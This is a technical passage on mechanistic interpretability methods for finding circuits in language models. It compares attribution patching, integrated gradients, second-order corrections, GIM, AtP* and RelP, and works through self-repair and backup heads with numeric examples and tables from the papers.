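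Two other versions fall in between. Marks and colleagues (2024), who look for circuits of learned features, mix the activations of one layer's parallel parts at a time. Counting only GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers, using five points per layer takes 24 × 5 = 120 passes. Miller and colleagues (2024) mix the outputs of all components in the same pass. Hanna and colleagues compared these versions with their own method on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The layer-by-layer version gave circuits about as faithful as those from their method, while the all-at-once version gave less faithful circuits on every task except IOI.

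The most surprising result was that EAP-IG beat a method with no mixtures on only one task, subject–verb agreement. That method averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. It also solves both toy examples, since the slopes at the two ends average 0.5 in the first and 4 in the second. It would fail on a metric that is flat at both ends and changes only in the middle. Its strong results suggest that such cases are rare in these tasks, or at least rarely affect whether a circuit works.

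### What averaging improved

Hanna and colleagues built circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching scores. On Greater-Than, small EAP-IG circuits scored about 0.1 higher in faithfulness than EAP circuits of the same size. On naming the country of a given capital city, the gap was at least 0.2 at every size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP found no usable circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block too low. Almost everything the model computes about the subject depends on that edge.

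Faithfulness on IOI improved much less. Circuits from exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off around 0.6 when the loss was based on the logit difference. EAP-IG didn't have this shortfall when the loss was KL divergence.

The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG helps because its scores are closer to those from exact patching. Its average error was usually smaller than EAP's, but the difference was much smaller than either error. Its scores also correlated better with the exact ones, at above 0.8 on every task. But when Hanna and colleagues ranked all the edges, EAP's order matched exact patching more closely, and EAP-IG did better only among roughly the top 50. Most of the model's 32,491 edges have almost no effect, so their order matters much less to a circuit than a few large errors near the top of the ranking.

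Other methods also try to avoid saturated gradients. One of them is EAP-GP (2025), which Zhang and Wang credit with finding more faithful circuits.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang kept the gradient at the starting point and added a term for how the gradient changes. They split the true change in the metric into three parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first part is the attribution patching estimate. H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives, which records how the slope along each dimension changes as the activation moves along each dimension. Multiplying H by δ on both sides gives one number, the curvature along the direction of the patch. The remainder contains the terms of third order and above.

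When a is a single number, δᵀHδ is the second derivative times δ². For M(a) = a², the second derivative is 2, so with δ = 2 the correction is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. Adding this to the first estimate of 4 gives 8, the true change. The corrected estimate is exact here because the second derivative is constant, so there is no remainder.

The correction doesn't help in the saturated example. The metric is flat at a = 2, so its slope and curvature are both zero there, and the corrected estimate is still 0. Finding the slope between 0 and 1 requires measuring the metric at another value of a.

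Building the full Hessian H would take a lot of compute, but the correction needs only its product with δ. A first backward pass gives the gradient. The gradient's dot product with δ is a single number, and a second backward pass differentiates it with respect to the activation to give Hδ. Another dot product with δ completes the correction. On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

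A large patch can make the corrected estimate worse than the original. Take M(a) = a + a² − a³/2, with a patch from 0 to 2. The true change is 2 + 4 − 4 = 2. At a = 0 the slope is 1, so attribution patching gives 1 × 2 = 2, which happens to be right. The second derivative there is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and raises the estimate to 6. This is too high because the correction uses the second derivative at a = 0 for the whole patch, while the curve soon starts to bend downwards.

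Zhang and Wang's remedy is to split the patch into K smaller steps and measure both the slope and the curvature again at the start of each. With two steps, the first goes from 0 to 1 and contributes 1 + 1 = 2. At a = 1 the slope is 1.5 and the second derivative is −1, so the second step contributes 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The total is 3, and the error has fallen from 4 to 1. In general, if the Hessian changes along the path at a rate of at most L, the remaining error is at most

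L × |δ|³ / (6K²)

so doubling the number of steps divides this limit by four. Several steps also help with saturation. With five steps, the estimate for the saturated example is −0.8, the same as integrated gradients gives with five points, because both measure the slope at the same places.

### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the method on 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and completing factual statements. For IOI they swapped the names, and for the other two they replaced the token in the third position with a random one. They used the log-probability of the correct next token as their metric.

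The main measure, the *top-5 relative error*, is the average size of the error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true scores. If the true effects run from −0.5 to 1.5 and the five estimates are off by 0.4 on average, the error is 20%.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, one head at a time, 10 points |
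|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of the error. On factual statements in the same model, the correction barely helped, and the top five scores were still off by almost half of the full range. Even integrated gradients, which would be exact with enough points, left an error of 40.57% on the factual task in Gemma-2-2B.

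The overshoot from the toy example also occurs in a real model, Pythia-410M, on IOI. Correcting in one step more than doubled the error, from 22.34% to 47.48%, because the patches were too large for a single second-order estimate. With five steps, the error was lower than with no correction, but only by about four percentage points.

Across all heads, not just the top five, one step reduced the median error by 72–90%, depending on the model. Most heads have small errors to begin with, and in GPT-2 small the median fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. The correction was also hardly needed for learned features, which are directions in the residual stream found by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. For about 2,500 such features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, uncorrected scores already correlated with exact patching at more than 0.999.

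The five-step correction and ten-point integrated gradients both use ten backward passes per head, and they performed about equally. Zhang and Wang could run both on nine combinations. Seven were statistical ties, and the correction won the other two by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. They also report that on Pythia-410M the five-step correction beat integrated gradients with 35 points, at 18.03% against 18.47%, with less than a third of the compute. But integrated gradients reached 17.26% there with only ten points, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method is more efficient.

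Zhang and Wang's stronger claim is that the one-step correction is faster than integrated gradients on large models. They estimate that integrated gradients at ten points would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, whereas the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. The correction needs two backward passes per head and ten-point integrated gradients needs ten, which explains a factor of five. The reported times differ by a factor of at least 20, so the rest of the saving probably comes from handling many heads at once. They describe computing one Hessian product for all the components together and reading off each component's share. This product also contains terms for interactions between heads, which don't contribute to the effect of patching one head alone, so the batched correction can differ from the one in the formula.

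### Finding the unreliable scores

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a component's *reliability score* as the size of the correction relative to the size of the estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

An R near zero means that curvature hardly matters, while a high R marks an unreliable estimate. For M(a) = a² with the patch from 1 to 3, R is 4/4 = 1, and the true change is twice the estimate. When R is above 1, a correction with the opposite sign to the estimate reverses the estimate's sign. Zhang and Wang set R to infinity when the estimate is zero, as in the saturated example. This flags the component even though the one-step correction can't fix the estimate.

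Zhang and Wang tested the score, R, on 3,600 measurements of attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, and counted an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. Flagging every estimate with R above 0.3 caught about 520 of the bad ones (89%) and missed about 65, but only 36% of the roughly 1,440 flagged estimates were bad. This is reasonable for a screening test, because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary check, while a missed component may never get another look. The rule was much more accurate when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, where even a tiny error is large in relative terms.

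They recommend scoring all components with attribution patching, flagging the unreliable scores, and correcting only those. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting every component with R above 0.1 achieved 97% of the possible improvement with a reported 28% of the compute. However, R contains the term that the one-step correction adds, so computing R for a component already gives its corrected score. The 28% figure seems to leave out the compute needed to calculate R. Flagging does save compute when the next step is more computationally demanding, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

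Another method, Guided-AP (2026), which Zhang and Wang developed with Minxing Zheng, patches a small number of components to measure their effects exactly. It then learns how attribution patching tends to err on these components and uses that pattern to adjust the scores of the rest.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang found almost no relationship between the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function and the gradient's error. This curvature, the function's second derivative, would be convenient for predicting the error because it is known in advance and needs no extra backward pass. But the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than leaving them uncorrected. Zhang and Wang conclude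 that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch, and that earlier corrections such as AtP* and GIM fall short because they adjust the calculation only locally.

The chain rule shows how both sources contribute. If f is the neuron's activation function, z its input, and g the effect of everything after it, then M = g(f(z)) and

M″ = g″ × (f′)² + g′ × f″

The first term comes from the later layers and the second from the neuron itself. An attention head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, with no activation function, so all the curvature must come from later components. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang also found that the Hessian changes fastest along the path for heads in the first layer and slowest for those in the last, which have little of the network after them. They did not find this clear trend in Gemma-2-2B.

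The paper's conclusion about later layers is well supported for heads, but not for individual neurons. In its own tests on Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when neurons were patched before the activation function and 4.3% when they were patched after it. The later layers are the same in both cases, so most of the larger error seems to come from the activation function. The local formula tested in the paper, ½ f″(z)δ², also leaves out the factor g′, the rate at which the metric responds to the neuron's output. Because this rate differs from neuron to neuron, f″ alone could correlate poorly with the total error even if the activation function caused much of it.

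### The case of layer 4, head 11

One head in GPT-2 small shows what a better estimate can change. Zhang and Wang ranked all 144 heads on 50 IOI prompts, by exact patching and by each estimate. Head 4.11 got these scores:

| Method | Effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7th |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27th |
| One-step correction | 0.404 | 12th |

Attribution patching underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4, so a circuit of the top 20 heads, or even the top 26, would have left it out. The correction recovered only about 39% of the missing effect, but that was enough to return the head to the top 20, which then contained the same heads as the exact top 20. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3, so a researcher would have known to check it before patching it.

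Wang and colleagues classify head 4.11 as one of two previous-token heads, although Zhang and Wang call it a known duplicate-token head. The duplicate-token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0. Wang and colleagues identified 4.11 by patching the paths into the induction heads' keys, where 4.11 and 2.2 had the largest effects. On sequences of random tokens, these two heads also attended more to the immediately preceding token than any others did. Wang and colleagues classify 9.9 as a name mover and 10.7 as a negative name mover, but Zhang and Wang swap the two labels.

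The error in the label doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on the measured effects. But it undermines Zhang and Wang's explanation for the low estimate, that the head's detection of repeated names interacts with the name swap. The role Wang and colleagues describe suggests a different explanation. A previous-token head is near the start of the circuit, and its signal has to pass through the induction heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers before it reaches the logits. Each of these stages can respond nonlinearly, which can make a linear estimate at layer 4 inaccurate.

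## How do attention and normalization hide a component's importance?

The signal from head 4.11 passes through several layer normalizations and attention softmaxes on its way to the logits. Both operations share out a fixed total, so when one component contributes less, the others count for more and the answer may barely change. This is a form of *self-repair*, in which the rest of the model compensates for a removed component and makes it look unimportant. Self-repair also occurs when backup heads take over from the name movers, but a softmax or normalization compensates within a single step. Even exact patching of one component misses this hidden importance, so a more accurate estimate of the patch doesn't recover it.

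### When two positions hold the same information

A position's *attention score* is its query–key product before the softmax turns it into a weight. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an attention head with three positions, whose weights are [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values are [1, 1, 0]. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

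Removing only the first attention score changes the weights to [0, 1, 0], and removing only the second changes them to [1, 0, 0]. The output is still 1 in both cases. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Patching either score alone therefore has no effect on the output, although together they determine the whole output. Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*.

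The gradient misses it as well. Let z be the model's output, a_j the attention score at position j, s_j its weight after the softmax, and g_j the rate at which z changes with that weight. The chain rule gives

∂z/∂a_j = s_j × sum over k ≠ j of s_k (g_j − g_k)

In the example, z can be the head's own output, so each g is just the value at that position. For the first position, the formula gives

0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

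even though g₁ is 1. Raising the first score moves weight from the second position to the first, and because the two values are equal, the gain and the loss cancel.

A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. With weights of [0.495, 0.495, 0.01], the gradient at the first score is 0.495 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005, which is still tiny. The gradients at both scores add up to only 0.01, so a small joint change has almost no effect either. The output drops much only when both scores fall far enough for the third position to get much of the weight. The example combines redundancy with the saturation that makes ordinary attribution patching fail on min(a, 1).

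Queries and keys affect a head's output only through the attention scores, while values bypass the softmax. Self-repair therefore lowers the attribution scores of components that determine where a head attends, but not those of components that supply the information it copies. In the IOI circuit, this error can affect the S-inhibition heads, because they feed the name movers' queries, and the previous-token heads, because they feed the induction heads' keys.

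The size of the error depends on what the competing positions contain. A name mover's attention to "Mary" raises the logit difference and its attention to "John" lowers it, so g differs between the two positions and the gradient does not cancel out. If a head split its attention between two mentions of "Mary" with similar values, most of the gradient would cancel.

### How often it happens

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on six datasets, including questions about Wikipedia articles and the sentiment of film reviews. They examined each set of attention weights that contained one of the most important 1% of weights and had at least two positions with a weight above 0.01. They counted a set as self-repair if g was nearly the same at all those positions, with a standard deviation below 10% of the mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average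 of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

These counts depend on the thresholds, which Edin and colleagues say they chose only to get cases to plot. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This confirms that the cancellation occurs in real models, but it doesn't show how much importance attribution misses overall, because the search selected cases where the formula already predicts a small gradient.

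### How normalization compensates

Suppose two heads each add a vector of length 2 to the residual stream in the direction that raises the logit difference, and everything else in the stream adds up to a vector of length 3 at a right angle to that direction. The stream's length is √(4² + 3²) = 5. If normalization divides the stream by its length, the part that affects the answer is 4/5 = 0.8.

Removing one head leaves 2/√(2² + 3²) ≈ 0.55, a drop of 0.25. If the length had stayed at 5, the result would have been 2/5 = 0.4, a drop of 0.4. Normalization makes up for more than a third of that loss by scaling up what remains. The ordinary gradient gives an even lower estimate of the drop, 0.14.

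Removing both heads reduces the value from 0.8 to 0. With the length held fixed, the estimates for the two heads are 0.4 each, which add up to this joint effect. The exact effects of removing each head alone add up to only 0.49. Fixing the length therefore makes the score a worse estimate of the effect of removing one head, but a better estimate of that head's share of the effect when both are removed. The compensation is probably weaker when a researcher patches in a corrupted output instead of removing the head, since the original and corrupted outputs often have similar lengths.

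### GIM: three changes to the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' method, *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), uses the EAP formula and leaves both forward passes unchanged, but computes the gradient differently. It takes about as much compute as EAP.

GIM's first change is to recompute the softmax weights during the backward pass after dividing the attention scores by a *temperature* of 2, which makes the weights more even. In the example above, [0.495, 0.495, 0.01] becomes about [0.467, 0.467, 0.066]. The formula now gives 0.467 × 0.066 ≈ 0.031 at the first score, about six times the original gradient, because the third position, which has a different value, has more weight. Edin and colleagues found this method by trial and error and chose the temperature using one model and two datasets. On the self-repair cases, the new gradient matched the effect of removing two attention scores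 together better than the ordinary gradient did.

GIM also freezes the normalization factor, treating it as a constant during the backward pass, as in the fixed-length calculation above.

The third change corrects double counting in products. Suppose an input X produces both a query, Q = 4X, and a key, K = 5X, and the attention score is their product. With X = 3, the query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180. Setting X to 0 reduces the score by 180. The gradient adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key:

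3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 3 × 120 = 360

This is twice the true change, because each term holds the other factor at its full value. GIM divides the gradient by two, which gives 180. It does this where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and, in most recent models, where one part of an MLP block multiplies another.

Halving is exact here only because X falls to zero. If X falls from 3 to 2, the score drops by 100, from 180 to 80. The gradient estimates a drop of 120 and GIM estimates 60, so the uncorrected estimate is closer. Edin and colleagues also point out that a component may feed mostly the query or mostly the key. If only the query changes, from 12 to 0, the ordinary estimate of 180 is correct, and halving it gives 90. Halving also affects rankings, because GIM divides the estimate by four for a path into a head's query, which passes through two products, but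 only by two for a path into its value, which passes through one.

### Which change matters most

Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately on a related task, scoring input tokens, because testing them on circuits would have taken more compute. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with blanks, one after another, and measured the average relative fall in the model's output. A larger fall means the method found tokens the model depends on. The table shows their results averaged over five models and six datasets.

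| Change | Added alone to the ordinary gradient | Removed from full GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax at temperature 2 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Frozen normalization | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Division by two at products | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The ordinary gradient scores 0.38 and full GIM scores 0.67. Removing the temperature change, the one designed for attention self-repair, barely affects the average score. It does help in some cases, such as Qwen 3B on hate speech detection, where removing it lowers the score from 0.63 to 0.50. Most of GIM's advantage comes from combining the other two changes. Freezing the normalization adds almost nothing alone, but removing it from the full method lowers the score by 0.12.

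Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over to circuits because the gradient calculation is the same. But replacing a word with a blank alters the input more than replacing one name with another, and halving at products works best when the alteration is large. Each change could therefore matter more or less for circuits.

### AtP*: recomputing the attention weights

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had already found in *AtP* that attribution patching often gives low scores to queries and keys with large effects. They argue that this happens because the softmax is saturated on the clean prompt but not after the patch.

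When only one key changes, that position's attention weight is an S-shaped function of its score. Suppose the clean score exceeds the log-sum-exp of the other positions' scores by 5, which gives a weight of 0.993. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.0066. If the corrupted key lowers the score by 6, the gradient predicts that the weight falls by 0.04. It actually falls by 0.72, to 0.27, which is 18 times the predicted drop.

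Their method, AtP*, replaces the linear estimate of this step with an exact calculation. For a query, it works as follows:

1. Save the queries from the corrupted run, and the keys and attention weights from the clean run.
2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and compute the new attention weights.
3. Subtract the clean weights, and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient at the attention weights.

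Only the part of the model after the softmax is still estimated linearly. Keys are harder, because changing one key affects the attention weights at every later position. Recomputing the whole softmax for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key alters only one term in each softmax, and Kramár and colleagues used this to reduce the time to the square of the length. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt pair in Pythia-12B, the correction removed most of the serious underestimates.

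AtP* and GIM therefore correct different errors. In the [0.5, 0.5, 0] example, AtP* estimates that removing either key has no effect, which matches exact patching. A query contributes to the attention scores at all positions, so patching it can lower both redundant scores at once, and AtP* then detects the effect that the gradient missed. So attention self-repair can hide a component's importance from both the gradient and exact patching if the component changes a single key, but only from the gradient if it acts on a query.

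### Effects that cancel between paths

AtP* also corrects a second error, which occurs when a component helps the answer along one path and hurts it along another. In IOI, a head that feeds both the name movers and the negative name movers could have this problem. Suppose a component's direct effect on the logits is 1.0 and its indirect effect through a later layer is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 25%, giving −1.0, the component's score is zero even though its true effect is 0.2.

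The correction, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.0. GradDrop then adds up the magnitudes of all the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, if the other estimates are all zero, the score is 1/11 ≈ 0.09, which is still below 0.2 but no longer zero. But taking magnitudes discards the sign, so the score doesn't show whether the component helps or hurts.

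Kramár and colleagues highlight the three MLP neurons whose ranks improved most with GradDrop. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low score, it must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer. For attention components in Pythia-12B, it improved attribution less than recomputing the softmax exactly.

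Kramár and colleagues check for components that AtP* still misses by setting aside the highest-scoring components and patching random subsets of the rest. If patching these subsets has only small effects, that puts a statistical limit on how large a missed effect is likely to be.

### Relevance propagation and RelP

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) is an older way of explaining a network's output. It starts with an output value, such as a logit, and works backwards, dividing that value among the inputs of each layer in turn. The divided amounts, called *relevance*, should add up to the same total at every layer. Multiplying each input by its gradient can break this rule. For the product 12 × 15 = 180, that method assigns 180 to each factor, or 360 in total, while LRP assigns 90 to each.

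LRP writes a component's relevance as its activation times a *propagation coefficient*. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put this coefficient in place of the gradient in the attribution patching formula:

score = (clean output − corrupted output) · propagation coefficient

The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, like attribution patching. Its rules for the backward pass overlap with GIM's because two of GIM's three changes come from earlier work on relevance propagation and self-repair.

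| Operation | GIM | AtP* | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention softmax | Gradient at temperature 2 | Exact recomputation for a patched query or key | Weights held constant |
| Normalization | Scale held constant | Ordinary gradient | Scale held constant |
| Product inside an MLP block | Gradient divided by two | Ordinary gradient | Gradient divided by two |
| Activation function | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | Output-to-input ratio held constant |

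The last rule can change the sign of a score. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, turns an input of −2 into about −0.046. The slope there is −0.085, because the curve dips slightly below zero before it rises. RelP replaces this slope with the ratio of output to input, which is 0.023, so the local dip doesn't affect the sign.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, swapping the two names to make the corrupted prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP did better in all eight models, with the largest gains on MLP outputs and the residual stream. They also used RelP to find circuits of learned features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, which were about as faithful as circuits found with integrated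 gradients, a method that takes more compute.

Despite these results, RelP may still miss some kinds of components. It holds the attention weights constant, so no relevance passes through queries or keys. In IOI, RelP therefore gives the S-inhibition heads no credit for their main role, which is to turn the name movers' attention away from "John". The test could easily miss this gap because it compared the combined outputs of attention layers, not those of single heads. Correlation also depends mostly on the largest effects, so it can be high even when a method misses some smaller ones.

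The choice of rules greatly changes the circuit. Li and Subramani ran RelP and EAP-IG on six tasks in five models, and the two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. They built each circuit from the components that were in the top 10% on at least half the prompts, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

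The two methods also select different kinds of component. EAP-IG selects more components from the early layers, and in the two Gemma 2 models its circuits are 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. So if one method leaves a component out of its circuit, that is weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

### Does GIM make single-head scores worse?

Zhang and Wang tested whether GIM reproduces the exact effect of patching one head. On 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching. The table shows each method's top-5 relative error and the share of the five most important heads that it ranked in its top five.

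| Model and task | Error, attribution patching | Error, GIM | Top five found, attribution patching | Top five found, GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 54.7% | 87.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 41.4% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 25.7% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 71.4% | 46.2% | 24.4% |

Part of GIM's larger error could come from scale, since its repeated halving shrinks many scores. But halving every score equally wouldn't change the ranking, and GIM's rankings were usually worse too. On factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM found about half as many of the top heads as attribution patching did.

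GIM is not designed to estimate single-head effects, so these results don't show that it fails at its own goal. In the normalization example, freezing the length gives each head a score of 0.4, exactly half of the joint effect. This would be an error in Zhang and Wang's test because removing one head has an effect of 0.25. They say that their results don't invalidate GIM for its intended use, and that accurate scores for components and faithful circuits of edges are separate goals. GIM does well on the MIB benchmark, which tests whole circuits.

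An appendix to the same paper reports the opposite result. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, across all heads and not just the top five, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, AtP* reduced it to 2.9%, and the Hessian correction reduced it to 1.0%. The two results are compatible if GIM improves the scores of the many heads with small effects but distorts the scores of the few heads with large effects. The tests also used different prompts, so the cause remains uncertain.

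It is also unclear how closely Zhang and Wang's versions match the original methods. They describe their version of GIM as a change to the softmax gradient and don't mention the other two changes, though they say they followed the public code. They had no official code for AtP*. They describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradient from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original blocks the gradient through each layer in turn. Edin and colleagues compared GIM with only the softmax correction from AtP*, so neither paper fully tests AtP*.

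GIM's main assumption is that every change affects all the interacting attention scores, which Edin and colleagues call naive. They say a joint estimate is right only if the change being studied would affect several of these scores at once. This is hard to determine for a component in an early layer, because the number of paths to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth. They suggest that a better method would first estimate which scores a change affects, and then choose between the joint and the individual effect.

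In the [0.5, 0.5, 0] example, a component that changes only the first position's key has no effect on the output by itself, but GIM can still give it a substantial score. Nanda recommends checking high-scoring components by exact patching, one at a time, which would reject this component as a false positive. To test whether the score is justified, a researcher has to patch the component together with those that can compensate for it.

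## How should credit be divided when one component can replace another?

Edin and colleagues' softmax example showed that even exact patching can miss what matters within one attention head when two positions hold the same information. The same happens between heads, where a component's score depends on what its possible replacements are doing.

### Two components, three ways of combining

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, A and B, whose outputs are added and then passed through an activation function. They made three kinds of *gate* by changing the function and one head's output. The AND and OR gates are numerical versions of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. AND outputs 1 only if both heads are active, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is. An ADDER gate outputs the sum of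 the heads' contributions, so if A supplies 1 and B supplies 1.5, the output is 2.5. They corrupt a head by setting its output to zero.

| Gate | Noising A | Noising B | Denoising A | Denoising B | Corrupting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Only the ADDER gate's separate scores add up to the joint effect. The noising scores add up to 2 in the AND gate and 0 in the OR gate, although corrupting both heads lowers the output by 1 in each. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the noising scores. It is −1 for AND, +1 for OR and 0 for ADDER.

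With two components, A's noising score equals the joint effect minus B's denoising score. Noising therefore credits A only with what it adds to B's effect, while denoising credits A with its full effect alone. The two scores average 0.5 for each head in both the AND and the OR gate, and the components' averages always add up to the joint effect. This average is the two-component case of the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to neural networks in 2020 as Neuron Shapley, which averages a component's effect over many combinations of the others. But a score of 0.5 doesn't show whether removing the head would break the gate or change nothing.

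Components in real models fit these patterns only partly. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured interactions in GPT-2 small. On the Greater-Than task, replacing the output of MLP block 1 with an average lowered the metric by 0.37, and replacing that of block 2 lowered it by 0.52. Replacing both lowered it by 1.11, which is more than the sum of the separate drops (0.89), so each block partly makes up for the loss of the other.

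IOI showed the opposite pattern. Corrupting induction head 5.5 lowered the logit difference by 1.08 and corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 lowered it by 1.21, but corrupting both lowered it by only 1.79. Head 8.6 uses information that comes from 5.5, so corrupting either one disrupts some of the same computation, and adding the two scores counts that shared effect twice.

### Sorting edges into gates

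An OR gate's output is already at its maximum on the clean prompt, so its gradient is zero and EAP finds neither edge. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other.

A circuit needs only one of the two edges to be faithful, because either edge alone makes the gate work. But removing that circuit from the full model doesn't stop the gate, because the other edge is still there. So a circuit can reproduce the model's behavior well and still leave out components that would also have to be removed to stop that behavior.

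Chen and colleagues propose running a circuit-finding method with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. They classify edges that only noising finds as AND edges, edges that only denoising finds as OR edges, and edges that both find as ADDER edges. When they did this with ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, one induction head needed input from both the previous-token and the duplicate-token heads. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

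The results of their follow-up test fit these labels. They removed either one or two edges into the same component and measured the change in the model's predictions. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one, while for OR gates, removing only one had little effect. Removing a circuit found using both directions also damaged the model more than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of edges. The gap was largest for EAP, as expected if EAP misses OR gates completely.

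The labels depend on the cutoff, however. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many additive edges appear only in the larger circuit and get labeled AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by using the same number of edges in both directions, but an additive edge close to either cutoff can still get the wrong label. The three gates also don't cover components that work against each other, like IOI's name movers and negative name movers.

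### The discovery of backups

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in the IOI circuit by knocking out the name movers and measuring the other heads' direct effects again. They labelled eight heads backup name movers because each had an effect above 2%.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers, where ablating one layer changes what later layers do. They called it the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more generally. They traced part of it to the rescaling in layer normalization and part to *anti-erasure*, in which a later component that normally cancels some of a signal cancels less when the signal weakens.

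IOI's negative name movers can compensate in this way because they lower the score of a name that earlier heads already predict. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that corrupting negative name mover 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25. After they corrupted the three name movers, also corrupting 10.7 lowered it by 0.27. The head's effect had therefore shifted by 1.52 toward the right answer, while the shifts for the eight backup heads add up to about 1.06. Such changes don't strictly add, but the comparison suggests that a large part of the repair comes from 10.7 no longer lowering the logit difference.

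The label "backup" also covers heads that do different things. Only four of the eight behave like name movers, and three of those (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are knocked out, so they are closer to weak, permanent name movers than to backups. Wang and colleagues labeled them backups because their effect after the knockout was large enough, without requiring that it had increased. The two heads whose effects increase most don't behave like name movers. Head 10.2 attends equally to both names, and its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and normally hurts the answer, but its effect rises from −0.36 to 0.24.

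### The interaction inside a single score

Interactions affect scores even when a researcher patches only one component, because the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt in noising and on the corrupted one in denoising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues write the difference as

noising score = denoising score + interaction

where the interaction is

LD(clean) − LD(clean, component corrupted) − LD(corrupted, component restored) + LD(corrupted)

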